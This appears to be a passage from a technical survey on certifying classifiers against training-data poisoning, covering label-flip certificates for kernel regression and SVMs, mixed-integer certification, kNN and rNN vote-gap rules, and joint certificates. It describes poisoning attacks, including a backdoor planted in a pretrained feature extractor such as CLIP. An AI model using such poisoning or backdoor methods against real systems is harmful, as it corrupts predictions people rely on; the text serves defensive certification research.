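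The method is also exact for binary classification, where the same restrictions are useful. If the operator of the spam filter knows that trusted staff entered some of the labels, the operator can exclude those labels from the ones the attacker may flip, and the radius stays the same or grows.

The weights depend on the test input, so the exact calculation must be repeated for each one. Meyer and colleagues also offer a faster method that computes the range of each regression coefficient over all allowed relabelings only once for all test inputs. This method sometimes fails to certify a robust prediction, because the ranges include combinations of coefficients that no single relabeling produces.

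Greedy counting would also certify the ridge classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues if the operator fixes the penalty λ in advance. On MNIST 1/7, it would have raised certified accuracy by less than ten percentage points, the gap between their certified accuracy and the accuracy under their greedy attack.

### Five votes and four answers

Smoothing can certify fewer label flips than exact counting does, for example with five equally weighted training labels, all "spam", and a noise rate of q = 0.3.

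| Method | Calculation | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | three flips turn 5–0 into 2–3 | 2 |
| Tight smoothing bound | worst losing share is 38.1% after one flip and 56.3% after two | 1 |
| KL formula with the true vote share | 0.605 / 0.678 = 0.89 | 0 |
| Chernoff bound, then KL formula | losing share is at most 64.7% | none |

With noise, the smoothed filter marks the email as spam whenever at least three of the five noisy labels are still "spam". This has a probability of 83.7%, so the losing verdict has 16.3%. The tight bound is computed for the worst function with this vote share. If the attacker flips one label, the probability of the relabelings that disagree with the original on that label rises from 30% to 70%. The worst function has all its losing votes there, so they grow by a factor of 7/3 to 38.1%, which is below half, and one flip is safe. If the attacker flips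 two labels, the relabelings that disagree on both go from 9% to 49%. The remaining 7.3% of losing votes are on relabelings that disagree on one of the two, whose probability doesn't change. The total is 56.3%, so the bound can't certify two flips.

The smoothed filter does survive two flips, since "spam" still wins 58.5% of the noisy votes when three "spam" labels remain against two. The bound is tight for a vote share of 83.7%, but it must also hold for functions that treat the five labels very differently from a simple count.

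The KL formula loses the remaining flip. The Chernoff bound is weaker still, because it can't even show that "spam" has a majority.

### The same comparison for n votes

The gap does not close as the number of votes grows. For n equal votes, all for the same label, the Chernoff bound on the losing share is the smallest value over s of

(qeˢ + (1 − q)e⁻ˢ)ⁿ.

The minimum is at e²ˢ = (1 − q)/q, which gives a bound of B = (4q(1 − q))^(n/2). Putting B into the KL formula and ignoring terms that don't grow with n gives

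certified flips ≈ n × [−log(4q(1 − q))] / [4(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)].

Under heavy noise, δ = 1 − 2q is small. The numerator is then about δ² and the denominator about 8δ², so the procedure certifies about n/8 flips. As q approaches zero, the numerator and the logarithm in the denominator both grow like log(1/q), and the number of certified flips approaches n/4. The exact radius is about n/2, so the procedure certifies between a quarter and a half of it.

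For 1,000 unanimous votes, including the terms left out above, the numbers are:

| Noise rate q | Certified by Chernoff and KL | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 117 | 499 |
| 0.3 | 126 | 499 |
| 0.1 | 144 | 499 |
| 0.01 | 179 | 499 |
| 0.0001 | 212 | 499 |

The exact radius is 500 if ties go to the winner. The certified radius approaches n/4 slowly as q shrinks, and q would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵ for the procedure to certify 0.24n. The n/8 figure also holds only with enough votes. At q = 0.3, the procedure needs 22 unanimous votes to certify a single flip, when the exact radius is already 10.

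For large n, the tight bound certifies between n/4 and n/2 flips, twice as many as the KL formula at every noise rate. So for an equal-weight vote, even the best possible smoothing bound only approaches the number that counting gives directly, and it does so only as the noise goes to zero.

### Wide networks as fixed-weight votes

A neural network's prediction becomes a weighted sum of its training labels if the network is wide enough and suitably trained. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Ajinkya Mohgaonkar, Lukas Gosch and colleagues, April 2026) uses this fact in a method called ScaLabelCert.

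The method relies on kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs are. The neural tangent kernel of a network is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at the two inputs, taken with respect to all its parameters and averaged over random initializations. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this kernel stays constant during training, and the trained network makes the same predictions as a kernel method. Training with regularized squared error gives kernel regression, and training with the soft-margin loss gives a support vector machine (SVM).

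Kernel regression has fixed weights for any penalty λ > 0. The weights are (Q + λI)⁻¹Qₜ, where Q is the matrix of similarities between training examples and Qₜ is the vector of their similarities to the test input. This expression contains no labels. When the similarity is an inner product of features, the weights are the same as in ridge regression. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore run the greedy attack on them unchanged.

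#### When an SVM's weights ignore the labels

An SVM predicts with the sign of α₁y₁Qₜ₁ + … + αₙyₙQₜₙ. Training chooses each αᵢ between 0 and a constant C, and the best choice normally depends on the labels. The αs minimize

−∑ᵢ αᵢ + ½ ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ yᵢyⱼαᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ.

The slope of this expression with respect to αᵢ is ∑ⱼ yᵢyⱼαⱼQᵢⱼ − 1, which is at most C∑ⱼ|Qᵢⱼ| − 1 whatever the labels are. If C is at most 1 divided by the largest row sum ∑ⱼ|Qᵢⱼ|, the slope is never positive, so raising αᵢ never makes the solution worse. Every αᵢ then equals C for every labeling, and the prediction is the sign of ∑ᵢ yᵢQₜᵢ, since the constant C doesn't affect the sign.

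Under this condition, the network's output on a training input never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Every training example therefore stays inside the margin, where the loss has its full slope, so all examples have equal weight and their influence on a prediction differs only through their similarity to the test input. The condition becomes stricter with more data. If 1,000 training examples each have similarity 1 to themselves and ½ to every other example, each row of similarities sums to 500.5, and C can be at most about 0.002.

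Such a small C limits how closely the classifier can fit the data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy by cross-validation over a range of values of C. Accuracy is constant throughout the small-C range, as it must be when C cancels out, and they judge it competitive with the accuracy at larger values. They did not run this test on MNIST, where the condition allows values of C on the order of 100.

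#### More than two labels

With K labels, the SVM or regression gives each label its own score, which is the sum of the weights of the training examples that carry it. To lift a rival label above the winner, the attacker can relabel one of the winner's examples as the rival, which closes the gap by twice that example's weight. Relabeling an example of a third label as the rival closes the gap by only that example's weight, but this can still be the better flip. If the winner's examples all have weight 0.1 and an example of a third label has weight 2, relabeling the third-label example closes the gap by ten times as much. If an example has negative weight, the useful flip is to the winner's label instead.

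For each rival label, the program sorts the possible reductions and counts how many it takes to close the gap. The certified radius is the smallest count over all rivals, minus one. The calculation checks only that the rival passes the old winner, so a third label might win instead. The minimum is still correct, because the same flips also put the third label ahead of the old winner, and it therefore needs no more flips than the rival.

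Finding the fewest flips that make a particular label win is much harder. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe this problem as NP-hard and compute lower and upper bounds instead. They need this minimum for EnsembleCert, their method for ensembles of models trained on separate parts of the data.

#### What ScaLabelCert certifies on images

On CIFAR-10, a single SVM trained on all 50,000 images keeps what Mohgaonkar and colleagues call "non-trivial certified accuracy" up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. That phrase could describe any accuracy above the 10% that a constant classifier gets. Still, Levine and Feizi's ensembles could not certify any test image beyond 500 flips, and the best smoothed classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues certified only 12.0% at 400.

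The network behind this result takes SimCLR features as input and has one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. Its tangent kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, up to a constant factor and, if the layers have bias terms, an added constant. When C is small, the classifier therefore sums the inner products between the test image and all training images of each category. Since the ten categories have 5,000 images each, it chooses the category whose average feature vector has the largest inner product with the test image. Moving one image from one average to another changes very little, which helps explain the large radii. The certificate shows that a very simple rule applied to good features learned without labels can tolerate many false labels. It doesn't cover deep networks trained directly on pixels.

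Kernel regression is harder to scale because it requires the full matrix of similarities between training examples. For CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes in double precision. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran stand-alone kernel regression only on MNIST 1/7. Its certified accuracy there was still close to 80% at the number of flips where the certified accuracy of the best ensemble of the same learner had fallen to zero.

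They also compared ScaLabelCert with a method that follows the range of possible parameter values through each step of ordinary gradient training. That method certified a single linear layer trained for two epochs on the same CIFAR-10 features. ScaLabelCert certified more at every setting they tried. The two learners differ, so the comparison reflects differences in both the proofs and the models.

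#### Finite networks

The certificate is exact only for an infinitely wide network. For a network whose narrowest layer has width w, the output differs from that of the kernel method by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Ignoring the constant, this bound falls slowly, from 0.22 at a width of 1,000 to 0.014 at a width of one million. Under the small-C condition, the SVM's outputs on the training data are never larger than 1, so a difference of 0.22 would matter.

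The risk is greatest for the last few certified flips. An exact radius uses up the whole margin, so after the worst attack of that size the kernel method's score may be barely on the right side of zero. A real network with a slightly different score could have changed its prediction. To guarantee a real network's prediction, an operator would have to subtract an allowance for this difference from the margin, which requires knowing the constant.

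### Learners whose weights depend on the labels

Greedy counting fails once a flip can change the weights. In an SVM with a larger C, many training examples lie on the correct side of the margin and have α = 0. The greedy attacker never flips them, because they contribute nothing to the score. But flipping such an example puts it on the wrong side, and its α can rise from 0 to C.

*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) says that exact answers about label errors are possible for linear regression because it has a closed-form solution, but that finding them is impractical even for decision trees. Exact certificates do exist for other learners, but so far only for small training sets.

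#### LabelCert

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam, Lukas Gosch and colleagues, ICLR 2025) introduces LabelCert, which also treats wide networks as SVMs. LabelCert allows any C, so the attacker's choice of labels and the SVM's training on those labels are two nested optimization problems. ScaLabelCert is a faster version for small C.

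Sabanayagam and colleagues merge them into one. For a fixed labeling, training an SVM is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) describes its solutions exactly. They add these conditions as constraints on the attacker's problem. Some constraints contain products such as z = αy, where both α and y can vary. Since y is either +1 or −1 and α lies between 0 and C, they can replace the product with four linear inequalities:

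−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α.

For y = 1 these leave only z = α, and for y = −1 only z = −α, so z always equals yα. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables are continuous and others can only be 0 or 1. For m training labels, it has 3m binary variables, which record whether each label is +1 or −1, whether its α is fixed at 0, and whether its α is fixed at C. The prediction is robust if and only if the program's optimal value is positive.

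Solving such programs is NP-hard in general, and the known algorithms can take exponential time, which limits what LabelCert can handle. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred training points, while *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts it at 20 to 40 labels in total, for binary tasks only. The hardness of the general problem does not show that certifying an SVM is itself hard, and for small C it is easy.

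Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using information from their neighbors. These tasks often have few labels. A binary version of the Cora-ML benchmark has only 20, so a 5% attack flips one label. Against one flip, certified accuracy is 79.1% for APPNP, which spreads information through the graph with a method based on PageRank. It is 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another graph network, and 22.7% for a neural network that ignores the links. Against four flips, no prediction by any model can be certified. Because the certificates are exact, these differences come from the models rather than from looser proofs for some of them.

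Sabanayagam and colleagues write that the only other way to get exact answers is to try every relabeling, which they call infeasible beyond one or two flips. That seems too pessimistic for the smallest datasets, since there are only 6,195 ways to flip one to four of 20 labels, and fitting an SVM to 20 points is quick. But there are more than 800 million ways to flip ten of 40 labels.

An exact certificate for one learner can also be smaller than an inexact certificate for another. On binary Cora-ML, a method that splits the labels among several models certifies 66.5% against one flip, according to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, while LabelCert, which is exact, certifies 68.7%. That difference is well within the variation between runs. Against two flips, the splitting method certifies 36.2% and LabelCert 32.6%.

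#### Any linear classifier

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (November 2025) proves hardness for a broader question, in which the attacker knows only that the victim will train some linear classifier. Gupta and colleagues look for the smallest number of label flips after which at least one linear classifier fits every poisoned label and gives the test input the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

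The proof translates a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of nodes in a graph that includes at least one endpoint of every link. Gupta and colleagues turn each node into a training example with its own feature and the label −1. Each link becomes an example labeled +1, with the features of both its endpoints and one extra feature. The test input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants the classifier to label it −1. To do so, the classifier must give the extra feature a negative weight. A link can then stay positive only if at least one of its endpoints has a positive weight, which requires flipping that endpoint's label. The smallest successful attack therefore flips the labels of the nodes in a smallest vertex cover.

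As printed, this argument works only for classifiers without a constant term, though the paper allows one. If every weight is ½ and the constant term is −1, the classifier fits all the original labels and already labels the test input −1, so the attacker needs no flips. The proof can be repaired by adding the all-zeros input, labeled +1, to the training set more times than there are nodes. A negative constant term would then require flipping every copy, which takes more flips than any vertex cover has nodes, and the rest of the proof holds.

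The hardness result does not conflict with the fast greedy method, which certifies one known learner. Gupta and colleagues' number describes the dataset and isn't a safe radius for every learner trained on it. On noisy data, an ordinary learner may change its prediction after fewer flips, because it can do so without fitting every label.

The RobustRange tool computes a lower and an upper bound on the number. For the lower bound, it splits the training data into small parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results. This is valid because a classifier that fits all the poisoned labels also fits those in each part. Tests on 15 public datasets found that the average robustness can be as low as 3%.

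#### Ordinary gradient training

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the infinite-width assumption by encoding the training run as a mixed-integer program. The program has variables for the poisoned data, the model's parameters and gradients at every training step, and the final predictions on the test data. It covers changes to inputs as well as labels. The objective is the attacker's goal, such as the number of test errors, so the guarantee in the paper's experiments applies to the test set as a whole.

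Any feasible solution is a real attack, and the solver also maintains a limit that no attack can exceed. If an attack reaches that limit, it is provably the worst one. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, but not an exact one.

Sosnin and colleagues tested only models with a single linear layer, on datasets with 80 to 320 training points. On Halfmoons, a synthetic task with 100 training points, the solver proved within one hour that its attack was optimal only when fewer than six labels were flipped. There are about 75 million ways to flip exactly five of 100 labels and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. For six or more flips, the solver still produced valid certificates. In all the experiments, earlier methods that track ranges of parameter values certified 0% accuracy.

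These certificates also assume a fixed random initialization and a fixed order of the training data, with each poisoned example taking the position of the original it replaces. A guarantee therefore holds for one random seed, and an operator who retrains with a different seed has to solve the program again.

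## Votes among nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor classifier has no training phase. It stores the labeled examples and classifies a test input by a vote among the labels of the closest ones. The voters are the k closest examples in k-nearest neighbors (kNN) and all examples within a distance r in radius nearest neighbors (rNN). If an attacker can only flip labels, the voters have equal weight and greedy counting certifies the vote exactly. An attacker who can insert, delete or rewrite examples can also change which examples vote. Jia and colleagues showed at AAAI 2022 that each poisoned example still corrupts at most one voter.

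### The rule and its proof

Suppose the winning label has A votes and the runner-up has B. The prediction stays the same as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

⌈(A − B + t)/2⌉ − 1,

where t is 1 if the winner would also win a tie with the runner-up, and 0 if it would lose one. This is the vote-gap rule with the training examples themselves as voters. It holds for kNN and rNN, for any distance measure, and against any mixture of insertions, deletions and modifications.

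Suppose a kNN classifier uses k = 5,000, and for one test input 3,200 neighbors vote for the winning label, 900 for the runner-up, and 900 for other labels. The winner leads the runner-up by 2,300 votes, so the certificate covers 1,149 poisoned examples, or 1,150 if ties favor the winner.

To prove the rule, suppose the poisoning size is e. Then the poisoned training set is missing at most e of the original examples and contains at most e new ones. Modifying ten examples removes ten and adds ten, so an attacker who inserts ten examples and deletes ten others has the same poisoning size, 10.

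In rNN, whether an example votes depends only on its own distance from the test input, so the attack removes at most e votes and adds at most e. In the worst case, all the lost votes were for the winner and all the new ones are for the runner-up, so the gap is still at least A − B − 2e. If e satisfies the rule, this bound is above zero when the winner would lose a tie and at least zero when it would win one, so the prediction doesn't change. Any third label started with no more votes than the runner-up, so it can't overtake the winner either.

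In kNN, only k examples can be neighbors. Inserting a new neighbor pushes another one out, and deleting a neighbor lets another example in, so we have to show that a single change can't set off a longer chain of replacements. Jia and colleagues state that at most e neighbors change but don't explain why, so we give the argument below.

Rank the examples by distance from the test input, and suppose some original neighbor x is still in the training set after the attack but no longer votes. Then all k current neighbors rank ahead of x. Those from the original training set also ranked ahead of x before the attack, so they were already neighbors. The attacker added the others, and there are at most e of them. If there is no such x, the only neighbors that no longer vote are those the attacker removed or modified, again at most e. In both cases at most e of the k votes change, and the rest of the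 proof is the same as for rNN.

### Why ties need a fixed ranking

The kNN proof assumes a single ranking by distance, but several examples can be equally far from the test input. Most kNN programs pick among them at random. Suppose k is 5,000, 4,800 examples are closer than some distance, and 400 are at exactly that distance. The program fills the last 200 places from those 400. Two runs on the same clean data could differ in 200 votes, which can move the gap by 400, so a prediction that the rule certifies against 150 poisoned examples could change without an attack.

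Jia and colleagues therefore require a fixed ranking of the training examples to break such ties, and it must keep the clean examples in the same order whatever the attacker adds. A shuffle that uses the size of the training set as its random seed would be repeatable, but a single insertion would change the order. They suggest ranking the examples by a cryptographic hash of their features and label, and in their experiments they use each example's position in the dataset.

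An attacker can craft examples whose hashes rank high, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof already allows the attacker's examples to rank anywhere. Exact duplicates share both a hash and a label, so it doesn't matter which of them votes.

Ties between labels also need a fixed rule, and Jia and colleagues choose the higher-numbered label. With two labels and an odd k, the labels cannot tie, and the rule gives the same radius for both values of t.

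### How tight the rule is for each attacker

The rule holds against every attacker, but an attacker with fewer options may need more poisoned examples than the rule implies. Jia and colleagues don't examine this, so the following arguments are reasoning from the definitions, not results from their paper. The table applies them to the vote of 3,200 to 900, with ties going to the runner-up, and shows how many poisoned examples the prediction actually survives. The rule gives 1,149 in every case.

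| The attacker can | kNN with k = 5,000 | rNN |
|---|---|---|
| flip labels | 1,149 | 1,149 |
| modify whole examples | 1,149 | 1,149 |
| only insert | 1,149 to 2,499 | 2,299 |
| only delete | 1,149 or more | 2,299 |

**Label flips.** This is the equal-weight vote again, so the rule is exact for both classifiers. Relabeling 1,150 of the winner's neighbors as the runner-up produces a tie at 2,050, which the runner-up wins. (If the tie-breaking hash includes the label, a flip can also cost an example at the outer edge of the neighborhood its place, but the attacker can choose examples further in.)

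**Modifications.** An attacker who can rewrite whole examples can also flip only their labels, so 1,150 modifications are enough. The proof shows that 1,149 are not, so the rule is exact here too.

**Insertions in kNN.** The attacker does best by inserting copies of the test input labeled as the runner-up. Each copy replaces the farthest remaining original neighbor, so the gap shrinks by two if that neighbor voted for the winner, by one if it voted for a third label, and not at all if it voted for the runner-up. The rule is exact only if the farthest neighbors nearly all vote for the winner. If the labels are evenly mixed at all distances, the prediction survives about 1,575 insertions. No prediction survives much more than k/2, because the copies alone would then be a majority.

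**Deletions in kNN.** The result depends on the examples just outside the neighborhood, which move up when the attacker deletes neighbors. The attacker's best use of m deletions is to remove m of the winner's examples from the k + m closest, leaving k to vote. The new gap is the winner's lead among the k + m closest examples, minus m. If the examples that move up all belong to the runner-up, 1,150 deletions are enough to change the prediction, and the rule is exact. If they are split evenly between the winner and the runner-up, the prediction survives about 2,300 deletions. If they mostly belong to the winner, it survives even more, because more of the winner's examples replace those the attacker deletes.

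A program can compute both kNN counts exactly from one sorted list of distances by increasing m until the gap closes for some rival label. If the attacker only inserts examples, the deletion count is the right one to use, because the operator holds the data after the insertions and wants to know whether deleting them would change the prediction.

**Insertions and deletions in rNN.** Because the number of votes in rNN isn't fixed, an insertion can add a vote for the runner-up, or a deletion can remove one from the winner, without affecting any other votes. Each change shrinks the gap by one instead of two, so the true radius against an attacker limited to one kind of change is about twice the stated one. The same holds for an attacker who can alter inputs but not labels, since moving an example into or out of the circle changes only one label's count.

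For rNN, a simple rule is exact in all these cases. If ties go to the runner-up, the prediction does not change under any i insertions and d deletions with i + d smaller than the gap. A modification counts as one insertion and one deletion, which yields the rule of Jia and colleagues.

The same factor of two appears in regression, where the prediction is a number. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, predict the median of the neighbors' values. To certify that the prediction stays below a threshold, they count how many values lie on each side of it, which is a vote between two labels. With the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a threshold of 5.4, the vote is four to one, so the median stays below the threshold after any one replacement, or after any two insertions or deletions. They prove that worst-case insertions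 and deletions have the same effect on a median, and they note that the radius for insertions and deletions is "about twice" the radius for replacements.

### The choice of k and r

Jia and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST and CIFAR10. They represented each image by its histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of edges, and measured the distance between two images as the sum of absolute differences between their features. They used k = 5,000 for both datasets. For rNN, they used r = 4 on MNIST and r = 20 on CIFAR10 because the datasets have different numbers of features.

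A neighborhood of 5,000 is very large, because a tenth of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images vote on each test image. Each category has 5,000 training images, so a perfect neighborhood would contain every one from the correct category.

This rule is why k has to be so large. With k = 1, inserting one copy of the test input with a false label changes the prediction, so every radius is zero. To certify 1,000 poisoned examples, the winning label has to lead the runner-up by more than 2,000 votes, which is impossible with k = 2,000. The lead has to be more than 80% of the votes with k = 2,500, 40% with k = 5,000 and 20% with k = 10,000.

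But a larger neighborhood also includes examples that are less like the test input, and more of these have labels that differ from its own. In the experiments, a smaller k or r gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the poisoning size grew. Choosing the noise rate q in label smoothing involves the same kind of tradeoff.

Beyond some point, a larger k also reduces even the best possible radius. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so no class can get more than 5,000 votes. With k = 5,000, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 2,499 poisoned images. With k = 10,000, at least 5,000 votes go to the other nine classes, so the runner-up has at least 556 and the radius is at most 2,221. With k = 50,000, every class gets 5,000 votes for every test image, and the classifier always gives the same answer.

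In rNN, the number of votes varies between test inputs. An image that resembles thousands of training images can have a very large vote gap, while an unusual one may have only a handful of neighbors. An image with no neighbors gets the highest-ranked label, with a radius of zero. This variation in votes suits a dataset like MNIST, where some digits are easier than others. In their work on the lethal dose conjecture, Wang and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9, and that we shouldn't expect these digits to be equally vulnerable to poisoning. In kNN, every test image has the same number of voters, so the radius can't exceed about half of k.

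Jia and colleagues found that rNN had higher certified accuracy than kNN at large poisoning sizes. They attribute this to a joint certificate for several test inputs at once, which their rNN results use by default and which kNN does not support. The comparison therefore doesn't show which classifier is better when each input is certified separately. They got similar results on images with a backdoor trigger.

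All of this assumes that the operator fixes k or r without looking at data the attacker may have poisoned. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, analyze a classifier that chooses k from its training data. When they can't prove that a prediction is robust, they search for an actual attack.

### Better features

Neighbor votes depend on how the distance between images is measured. If images are compared by a summary of their edges, a photograph of a cat may be close to many photographs of dogs, which then vote for the wrong label. Certifying a prediction against 500 poisoned images with k = 5,000 requires the right label to lead by more than 1,000 votes, a fifth of the neighborhood. Better features can increase the lead without any change to the classifier or the proof.

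Jia and colleagues kept k at 5,000 when they switched from HOG to CLIP features on CIFAR10, so the 43.0% gain in certified accuracy at 500 poisoned images came from the features alone. They don't say whether the gain is relative or a difference in percentage points. They tuned r so that rNN and kNN had about the same accuracy without an attack, and CLIP features also improved rNN's certified accuracy.

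Experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the robustness comes from the features. They trained an ensemble of models on separate parts of the data, using a learner derived from the nearest-neighbor method, and got about the same robustness as with neighbor votes.

#### Few labeled examples

Pretrained features have made it practical to classify with only a few labeled examples per category, and researchers have used kNN as a baseline for this task. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) takes features from CLIP or from DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million images. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP for images and a similar model, GraphCLIP, for two networks of scientific papers, Cora and CiteSeer. Its main test has five labels with ten examples each. The attacker may rewrite any T of the 50 examples, but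 each label must still have ten.

The table shows their certified accuracy for kNN, and for two other methods at T = 3. Those two are FCert, by Wang, Zou and Jia, and LeFCert, which Lai and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | kNN, T = 0 | kNN, T = 1 | kNN, T = 3 | kNN, T = 5 | FCert, T = 3 | LeFCert, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (small photographs) | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
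| tieredImageNet (photographs) | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% | 70% | 92% |
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 86% | 78% | 46% | 0% | 66% | 84% |
| Cora (papers) | 74% | 58% | 20% | 0% | 31% | 45% |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 59% | 49% | 9% | 0% | 19% | 49% |

The zeros at T = 5 follow from the vote-gap rule if k is 10, the value Wang, Zou and Jia's setup gives for ten examples per label. With k = 10, even a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against at most four poisoned examples. The other two methods also drop to zero at T = 5, when the attacker can replace half of a label's examples.

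The image results come from only 50 test images, so each image accounts for two percentage points. The difference between 48% and 56% for kNN could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 48% and 96% could not.

Wang, Zou and Jia argue that earlier certified methods, including kNN, do not make full use of good features. A kNN vote ignores how much closer the winning label's examples are than the others. Their method, FCert, measures the distance from the test input to each of a label's examples, discards the few largest and few smallest distances, and averages the rest. It predicts the label with the smallest average. An attacker who rewrites one of the winning label's examples can at most replace the smallest distance with a very large one, so the average covers distances one place higher in the sorted list. Wang, Zou and Jia calculate the worst shift for every label and prove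 that the certificate is exact, apart from ties. LeFCert trims distances the same way but also compares the test input with a text description of each label, which the attacker can't rewrite.

kNN has a further weakness when the attacker can poison T examples of every label, which Wang, Zou and Jia also test. All labels compete for the same k places. With five examples of each of five labels and k = 5, the attacker can move one example of each rival label on top of the test input. Only one place is left for the correct label, and a unanimous vote becomes a five-way tie. FCert scores each label separately, so the rivals can't crowd out the correct label's examples.

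However, part of the gap in the table may come from the certificate rather than from kNN itself. Suppose a test photograph shows a dog, and the five labeled dogs are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from it. The five labeled cats are at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, and all other examples are farther away. With k = 5, four dogs and one cat vote, so the rule certifies one poisoned example. FCert trims two distances at each end for each class and compares the middle ones, 3 for dogs and 5.5 for cats. At worst, two poisoned examples could change these to 5 and 5.5, 4 and 4.5, or 3 and 3.5, depending on how many are in each class. The dogs remain closer in each case, so FCert certifies two poisoned examples.

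But kNN's prediction also stays correct here with two poisoned examples. The vote-gap rule lets the attacker turn two dogs into cats, leaving three dogs and seven cats, whereas this attacker has to keep five of each. Whether the attacker rewrites two dogs, two cats or one of each, the best they can do is a vote of three dogs to two cats. If the published kNN figures come from the vote-gap rule, as the descriptions in both papers suggest, they may understate how robust kNN is against this attacker.

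### What trusting a pretrained extractor assumes

The rule treats the distance between any two clean examples as fixed, so with CLIP features it holds only if CLIP itself wasn't poisoned. CLIP was trained on data from the Internet, and the certificate doesn't count poisoned examples in that data.

If the assumption fails, a wrong prediction can come with the largest possible radius. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in the extractor, so that any photograph with a certain sticker gets the features of a cat. The 5,000 nearest neighbors of a dog with the sticker could then all be genuine, correctly labeled cats. The vote would be unanimous, and the certificate would cover 2,499 poisoned examples. The proof would be correct, since no change to 2,499 labeled examples could alter the prediction, but the attack works through the extractor and doesn't require changing any of them.

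*Semantic Shield* (2024) describes an attacker who adds a small patch or faint noise to some images, pairs them with captions they choose, and publishes them on the web in the hope that someone will scrape them for training. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, which appeared in September 2026, addresses the same problem.

Even with a trusted feature extractor, the guarantee can fail if a later step depends on the poisoned data. For example, many programs divide each feature by its largest value in the training set before computing distances. An attacker who inserts one example with an enormous value would shrink that feature to almost nothing in all the others, and could reorder every neighborhood at once. To keep the guarantee, the operator has to take the scaling constants from a source the attacker can't alter, or leave the features unscaled.

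## Certifying many predictions against one poisoned dataset

Certified accuracy sums pointwise certificates, so it allows a different poisoned dataset for each test input, although a real attacker must use the same one for all of them.

Suppose an attacker can change either of two correct spam predictions, but no single poisoned dataset changes both. The pointwise count includes neither prediction, although at least one always stays correct. A joint certificate, which other papers call a collective certificate, bounds how many predictions any one poisoned dataset can change.

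A joint certificate can certify test accuracy but not a specific data point, because it can't show which predictions survive. *Run-Off Election* (2023) draws this distinction.

### The joint certificate for rNN

Jia and colleagues derived a joint certificate for rNN that applies to a group of test inputs whose predicted labels are all different. At poisoning size e, the attacker can insert up to e examples and delete up to e, and the proof treats insertions and deletions separately.

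An inserted example may lie close to several test inputs and add a vote to each one's runner-up label. The proof assumes the worst case, where all e insertions count against every input in the group. A deleted example has only one label, and the winning labels in the group all differ, so deleting it removes a winning vote from at most one input. The attacker therefore has to divide the e deletions among the inputs.

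After e insertions, the winning label for an input with vote gap g still leads by g − e votes. To change the prediction, the attacker must delete at least g − e of the winner's votes, or one more if the winner would win a tie. The attacker can change the most predictions by starting with the input that needs the fewest deletions and continuing in increasing order until the e deletions run out.

Suppose two correct predictions each have a vote gap of 5, the attacker can modify three training examples, and ties go to the runner-up. Three modifications can shrink either gap by six, so the attacker can break either prediction alone. After three insertions, each prediction still leads by two votes, so breaking both takes four deletions. The attacker has only three, so the certificate guarantees that at least one of the two predictions stays correct.

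The calculation is the same for larger groups. Here the group contains five correctly classified digits, and the poisoning size is 1,000:

| Predicted digit | Vote gap | Deletions needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 1,300 | 300 | 400 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 500 | 900 |
| 0 | 1,900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 2,600 | 1,600 | 3,400 |

With 1,000 deletions, the attacker can change at most three predictions, so at least two of the five stay the same. The pointwise rule certifies only the 1, whose gap is above 2,000.

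The theorem as printed has a small error. It sorts the inputs by vote gap, but two inputs with the same gap need different numbers of deletions if the predicted label would win a tie for only one of them. If the input that needs more deletions comes first in the attacker's order, the certificate can guarantee one prediction too many. Sorting by the number of deletions fixes this.

The certificate is also looser than necessary, because it counts every insertion against every input. With gaps of 4 instead of 5, one deletion is then enough to overturn each of the two predictions, so the certificate guarantees neither. But if the two runner-up labels differ, an inserted example can add a vote to only one of them. Three insertions and three deletions then close at most six votes of the combined gap of eight, so at least one prediction survives. With only two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam",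 the runner-ups in a group always differ, because each input's runner-up is the other input's winner.

### Why the argument fails for kNN

In kNN, an attacker can remove a vote for the winning label without deleting any training examples, because each inserted neighbor pushes out an old one. A single insertion can remove such a vote from several test inputs at once.

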